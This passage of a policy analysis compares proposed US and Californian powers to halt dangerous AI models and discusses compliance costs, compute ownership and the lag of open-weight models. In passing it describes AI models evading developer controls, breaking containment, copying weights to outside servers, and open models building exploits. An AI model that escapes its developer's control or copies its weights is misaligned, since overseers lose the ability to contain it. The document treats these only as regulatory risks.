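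Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which could include a cloud company that keeps the model running.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico reported on 16 October, uses the same figures for deaths and damage, but a judge would decide whether to suspend the model. The Commerce Department would request the suspension from the federal district court in Washington. CNA reports that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

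| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Warner's Secure AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Frontier models | Dangerous capability |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody |
| Proof required | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Imminent risk and, in one critic's reading, no other way to prevent it | None, since it provides only for access |
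| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes | No, applies before release |
| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules and perhaps state suspensions | No override reported |

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions the bill but does not give its terms.

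As algorithms improve, the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold would miss more dangerous models. The bill tells officials to take algorithmic improvements into account, but the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold by regulation, not lower it. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish says, the secretary already could not use this power against those models.

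The wording may also exclude a training run in progress. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has completed 4 × 10^25 FLOP of a planned 2 × 10^26 could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet.

The bill would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model above the threshold because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based largely on such a risk. But the government could still use such a letter against a model below the threshold, or against one above it for a different reason. Developers of smaller models would therefore have less protection from improvised orders.

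### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Mowshowitz's second thezvi article collects comments from critics of Anthropic's draft. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He mainly objects that the draft leaves regulators little power to write detailed rules and makes an emergency shutdown harder. The draft would only require independent evaluators to register, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. He credits the draft with giving evaluators better access to information.

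Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects to the draft's burden of proof. He reads the draft as requiring the department to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, with the judge giving the department's view no special weight. The judge also has to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin argues that courts could find it harder to stop a dangerous model under this draft than under current law.

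Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power when they need it. He said the damage figures come from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. Under changes made since the summer, he added, a court could halt internal use as well as a public release, and developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

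His concern about abuse is reasonable. The June order was a secret letter that took effect immediately, and the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Bullock accepts that someone who distrusts the executive might want to limit its shutdown power. But a judge can still act quickly. Mowshowitz notes that under the workplace safety law Cimino cited as a model, a court can issue a temporary order without hearing the company first. The draft's heavy burden of proof is therefore harder to defend than its use of a judge.

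Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with CNA's report that the draft bars any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic would have to clarify whether BIS, part of the Commerce Department, could send another letter like the one in June.

### State laws and the bills' prospects

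Whether federal law should override state AI law is a separate dispute. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new duties on developers covering the disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Mollenkamp reports that an earlier discussion draft by the same sponsors would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date. Republicans are also divided. Representative Chip Roy called a federal override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

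Calvin believes Anthropic's draft would go further and stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. That could block the kind of order the eight states want against OpenAI. Cimino said the company would revise the text to show that states keep an important role, including in rules on a developer's ability to shut down its models.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Jay Obernolte's office (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that House leaders sent it to two committees. Neither it nor Warner's bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December. Members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

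### California's proposed shutdown order

California's November recommendations would give the state its own power to halt a model. Officials could use this power if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News. A halt order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where the developer refuses to contain the system itself.

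Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposal would let officials act before a judge does, but a developer could go to court immediately. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For instance, they might cut off a model's internet access but leave the model running. They would also have to cancel the order once the danger has passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

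The reference to human control could make the power useful earlier than the federal bills. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, involved a loss of control but caused far less harm than those bills specify. Officials would still have to hear about the risk in time and show that it was serious.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not clearly prevent California from creating this power to order shutdowns, because such orders are not among the three areas the Act reserves for federal law. But it would probably block the state's proposed independent testing and wider incident reports. California could then have the authority to stop a model while depending on federal officials for much of the evidence it needs to do so.

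Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. This is simple for a model that runs only on clusters they control, even if those clusters are in another state. If an agent has copied the weights to someone else's server, the developer can stop its own copies, but someone still has to find the copy on that server.

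## Effects on developers, suppliers, small firms and foreign states

Many compute rules burden people they don't address, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did when it cut off American users too. Paperwork is rarely the largest burden.

### What the rules cost each group

There are few official estimates of the paperwork burden. When BIS proposed quarterly reports on training runs and clusters in 2024, it expected at most 15 companies to file them and estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company would pay €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That study covered uses such as hiring, so it is only a loose guide to the costs for frontier models. Neither estimate includes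 independent audits or tests for dangerous capabilities. If a frontier developer needed ten specialists for that work at $400,000 each, it would pay $4 million a year.

Reports, audits and security standards fall mainly on the largest developers, which can easily afford them. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends 10,000 times that $4 million on compute each year. A suspension costs far more. A model earning $10 billion a year would lose about $520 million in a 19-day suspension like the one in June. Developers can lawfully reduce their exposure by training below a threshold or, if the duties begin at release, by keeping a model for internal use.

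Cloud companies have to check some customers and get their sites approved, and the main cost to them is delay. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening three months late costs it $178 million, and opening a year late costs $543 million. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million, less than the year's delay. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, and its figures apply to delay from any cause. They still suggest that an audit like the one in Texas costs a developer little if the developer only has to answer questions, but a great deal if the site has to wait for the results.

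A cloud company can respond to regulation by building elsewhere, which limits how strict a host state can be. In the same model, the United Arab Emirates and the United States are the most attractive of ten countries to build in. If American sites took a year longer to open, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

Chip makers need export licences and must identify their buyers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity. While chips are scarce, a maker that is refused a licence can usually sell the chips to someone else, so the refusal hurts it less. Chips designed for one market, such as the H20 that NVIDIA had to write off, are an exception. Makers can redesign their products to fit the limits or stop selling, as NVIDIA did in November.

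Most start-ups are below the thresholds and pay indirectly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some venture investors fear higher costs for their companies even when the law does not cover them. It also mentions critics who expect companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue. That concern seems exaggerated, since few companies would give up growth to save $4 million, which is less than 1% of $500 million.

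Universities rarely reach a training threshold, though a European university with 400 H100s would have to file energy reports. Their problem is the price of chips. CNAS wants Congress to put much more money into the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, and SB 53 set up the CalCompute consortium to plan something similar in California. Public funding is small compared with private investment. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

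Publishers of open-weight models have so far avoided most duties because their models are trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, both below the EU's threshold. The EU exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. A publisher near the threshold can keep its largest model closed. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max, which a speculative estimate puts at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only as a service and publishes smaller models, though its reasons may be commercial.

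Export controls and limits on remote access are aimed at Chinese developers and affect them mainly by making chips scarce. These developers can lawfully rent a limited number of chips abroad, train models more efficiently or buy from Huawei. But Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The AI Act also applies to Chinese developers that sell in Europe.

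The table shows how each rule affects developers and suppliers, and how states can use it.

| Actor | Chip export rules | Site and grid rules | Customer checks | Reports and audits | Orders to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developers | Through their suppliers | At sites they build | As customers | Directly | Directly |
| Cloud companies | Directly | Directly | Carry them out | Only for their own models | May have to cut off a customer |
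| Chip makers | Directly | No | Check their buyers | No | No |
| Start-ups | If abroad | Rarely | If from a restricted country | Below most thresholds | As users of the model |
| Universities | If abroad | EU energy reports | If from a restricted country | Below most thresholds | As users of the model |
| Open-weight publishers | Depends on country | Rarely | Depends on country | Mostly below thresholds | Only useful before release |
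| Chinese developers | Main target | Chinese rules | Main target | In the EU, above the threshold | Where they sell a service |
| States with large sites | Only if they control part of the supply | Can impose | Can impose | Can impose | Can impose |
| States without them | Depend on others | Little to regulate | Few providers | For models sold there | Can bar a service |

### Who holds the compute

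Shares of AI compute depend on whether one counts the owner, the location or the user.

| Measure | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, end of 2025 | 71% |
| Owned by Google alone, end of 2025 | About 25% |
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Delivered to the United States since 2022 | 72% |
| Delivered to China since 2022, with its own chips | About 10% |
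| Located in the European Union, 2025 | Under 5% |

The EU figure comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI, which also found that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024. Most of the duties described here did not yet exist then, so the cost of compliance cannot explain the rise.

The two figures for China differ partly because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled chips. Google holds about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, which implies that the total is about 20 million and that Chinese owners hold just over 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling through 2025 added another 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China's share to between 8% and 9%.

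The developers that train frontier models use much less computing power than the cloud companies own. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, which is 36% of the world total of 17.1 million in the Stanford HAI index, or 31% of the 20 million implied by Epoch AI's figures. The estimates for Google and Meta are particularly uncertain, because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips.

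### Do the rules protect incumbents?

A cost that is the same for every company burdens small ones most. Large companies also have more say in how legislators write the rules. According to the Stanford index, industry's share of the witnesses on AI in US congressional hearings rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that a rule comes to serve the industry it regulates. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

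The usual reply is that high thresholds exempt all but a few developers, and the 2026 record in the United States supports this. In January, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers under California's law. Brookings counts five to eight covered companies, including Microsoft and Meta, but also claims that no current model reaches the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These claims conflict, because revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 was trained with five times the threshold amount of compute, which contradicts the claim that no model reaches it. Neither LawAI nor Brookings lists a small start-up. LawAI did not class xAI as a large developer, but SpaceX has since bought it, and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

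The EU's lower threshold is harder to defend on this ground. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that the French start-up Mistral had already crossed the threshold. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which prefers thresholds based on firm size, but later evidence is consistent with his prediction. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the threshold should change over time and officials should also use measures of capability.

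The level of the threshold matters because compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of smaller training runs. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, so compliance at $4 million adds 3%. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, so the same compliance adds 29%. A well-funded start-up would barely notice an extra 3% but might train a smaller model to avoid an extra 29%. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that many more developers will face this choice by 2028. The EU could raise the threshold and rely on its power to designate smaller models that prove dangerous.

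The American thresholds benefited efficient challengers in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the frontier without training a model estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, whether by Epoch AI or by the rule of thumb, so they did not have to report to California. A law would have to cover these companies to protect incumbents from them. Export controls do hold back Chinese competitors, but their purpose is national security, and they also reduce NVIDIA's sales.

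Mother Jones criticizes Anthropic's draft federal bill for its high threshold for harm, its short list of dangers and its possible override of stronger state laws. The magazine adds that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had advocated these "sensible policies" since June.

These objections fit a different kind of capture, in which a company writes weak rules for itself instead of heavy ones for its rivals. The draft's burden of proof and its limits on the states would both help Anthropic in a dispute. Supporting SB 53 also committed Anthropic to little that was new, since Brookings reports that the company already did most of what the law requires. This is a good reason for legislators to get cost and risk estimates from people the developers don't pay, though it doesn't prove that the rules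 are bad, because a company can benefit from a sensible law.

### Compute as a means of coercion

A government that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a harmless one. It might cut off a company that criticises it, or offer chips only to companies that cooperate. Five American firms own most AI compute, so officials would need to pressure very few people. The June order to Anthropic showed how quickly officials can act without a hearing, though it was not necessarily retaliation, since the government lifted it after the company added a filter.

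Companies have similar power over one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers, and SpaceX rents chips to both Anthropic and Google. Google and SpaceX each develop competing models. If either declined to renew a contract, it could slow a rival without breaking any AI law. Only competition law or a contract with a long notice period would protect the customer.

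The risk of surveillance depends on what the rules require providers to collect. Records of customers with thousands of chips reveal little about ordinary people. A filter that scans every query for signs of a cyberattack poses a greater risk, because a government could have the provider change it to look for political views.

Supporters of compute rules have proposed several safeguards. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, use methods that protect privacy and review the controls regularly. Narrow data requests and warrants would protect large customers, and court review and expiry dates would limit orders to halt a model. Montana went further in 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, which lets the state restrict lawful private computing only if it shows a compelling need and keeps the restriction narrow. The act does not bind the federal government.

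Sastry and colleagues also raise the possibility of dividing control over the riskiest training among several parties. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would approve 10% of abusive orders and 90% of justified ones. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of abusive orders get through, but 27% of justified ones fail, which makes the power unreliable. If two approvals are enough, 2.8% of abusive orders get through and 2.8% of justified ones fail, compared with 10% of each under a single official. This benefit disappears if one president can dismiss all three officials.

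These safeguards work best for reports and court orders. They are weakest for remote off-switches in chips, because anyone who obtained the keys could disable computers around the world before a court could hear the case.

### How long a restriction delays a capability

Restrictions on leading developers do not bind everyone who publishes weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The lag in hacking is longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

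The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a Claude model from February 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a Claude model from November 2025. This four-to-seven-month gap was narrower than the six to ten months AISI found for models released from January to September 2025.

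Suppose a government stops the leading developers from offering a capability for *D* months. Open-weight developers usually follow after *L* months, but may need *d* months longer if they can no longer learn from the closed model's answers. Then:

delay in months = the smaller of *D* and *L* + *d*

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, and restricting a closed model doesn't slow their development, a year-long restriction delays general access to its capabilities by only four months. If open-weight developers need three more months without the closed model's answers, the delay is seven months. A six-week restriction delays access by the full six weeks, because it ends before open-weight models catch up. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days, slightly longer than the average lag.

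The formula depends on the lag staying the same and on open-weight developers having enough compute. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models on offensive hacking. The lag for the most advanced skills could therefore exceed four months. The test also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work.

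AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models. In four months, they can find flaws in widely used software and ship several rounds of updates, but these help only users who install them. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes to build working attacks before the fixes reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. Hospitals and factories with old equipment can take years to replace it. Four months is also too short to pass most laws or to develop and authorise new vaccines. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

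At first, most people need rented servers to run a frontier open-weight model. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the capabilities of frontier models within a year. By then, cloud companies can't see who is using the capability, so a government that wanted to keep it from spreading would have to stop developers from publishing weights. The White House's voluntary reviews did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A mandatory American rule would not stop a Chinese publisher.

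A ban would also take the model away from defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July intrusion. A narrower rule would require testing each open model before publication and hold back only those with a dangerous capability that defenders need time to prepare for.

### States without large compute

Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site in Indiana. By the Stanford index's count, Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI clusters in 2025, more than North America's 41, but most are small by American standards. The Middle East and North Africa had three, and South Asia had two.

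A state without large clusters has no training runs to inspect or shut down, but it can still regulate what companies sell to its citizens. South Korea's compute threshold, for example, applies for now mainly to models that foreign developers trained elsewhere. The EU can do this more effectively because few developers would give up its market, whereas a small country that demanded an audit might lose the service.

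Such states also depend on decisions in Washington. Users in every country lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although their governments had no part in the dispute. Building a domestic data centre only partly reduces this dependence, because the chips still need an American licence. It is also slow. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories" by June 2025, but construction had not begun a year later.

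Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their sites, electricity and supply chains, and agree on common rules for transparency and incident reports. A country with few chips may be able to offer something else, such as expertise or land with a quick grid connection. The United Kingdom, for example, gets to test frontier models because AISI's staff are good at it. But members of a coalition led by the country with three-quarters of the compute would not be equal unless the agreement gave them a right to the reports and a say before anyone cut off their access.

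Open-weight models are the cheapest way for states without large compute to protect themselves against losing access to foreign AI services. AISI notes that users can run these models privately and that the provider can't change or withdraw them. A government that fears losing an American service can keep a copy of an open-weight model, though it will be several months behind the best closed models. If the leading powers restrict open-weight models to prevent misuse, states without large compute would lose that alternative, so they have a strong reason to ask for guaranteed access to closed models in return.
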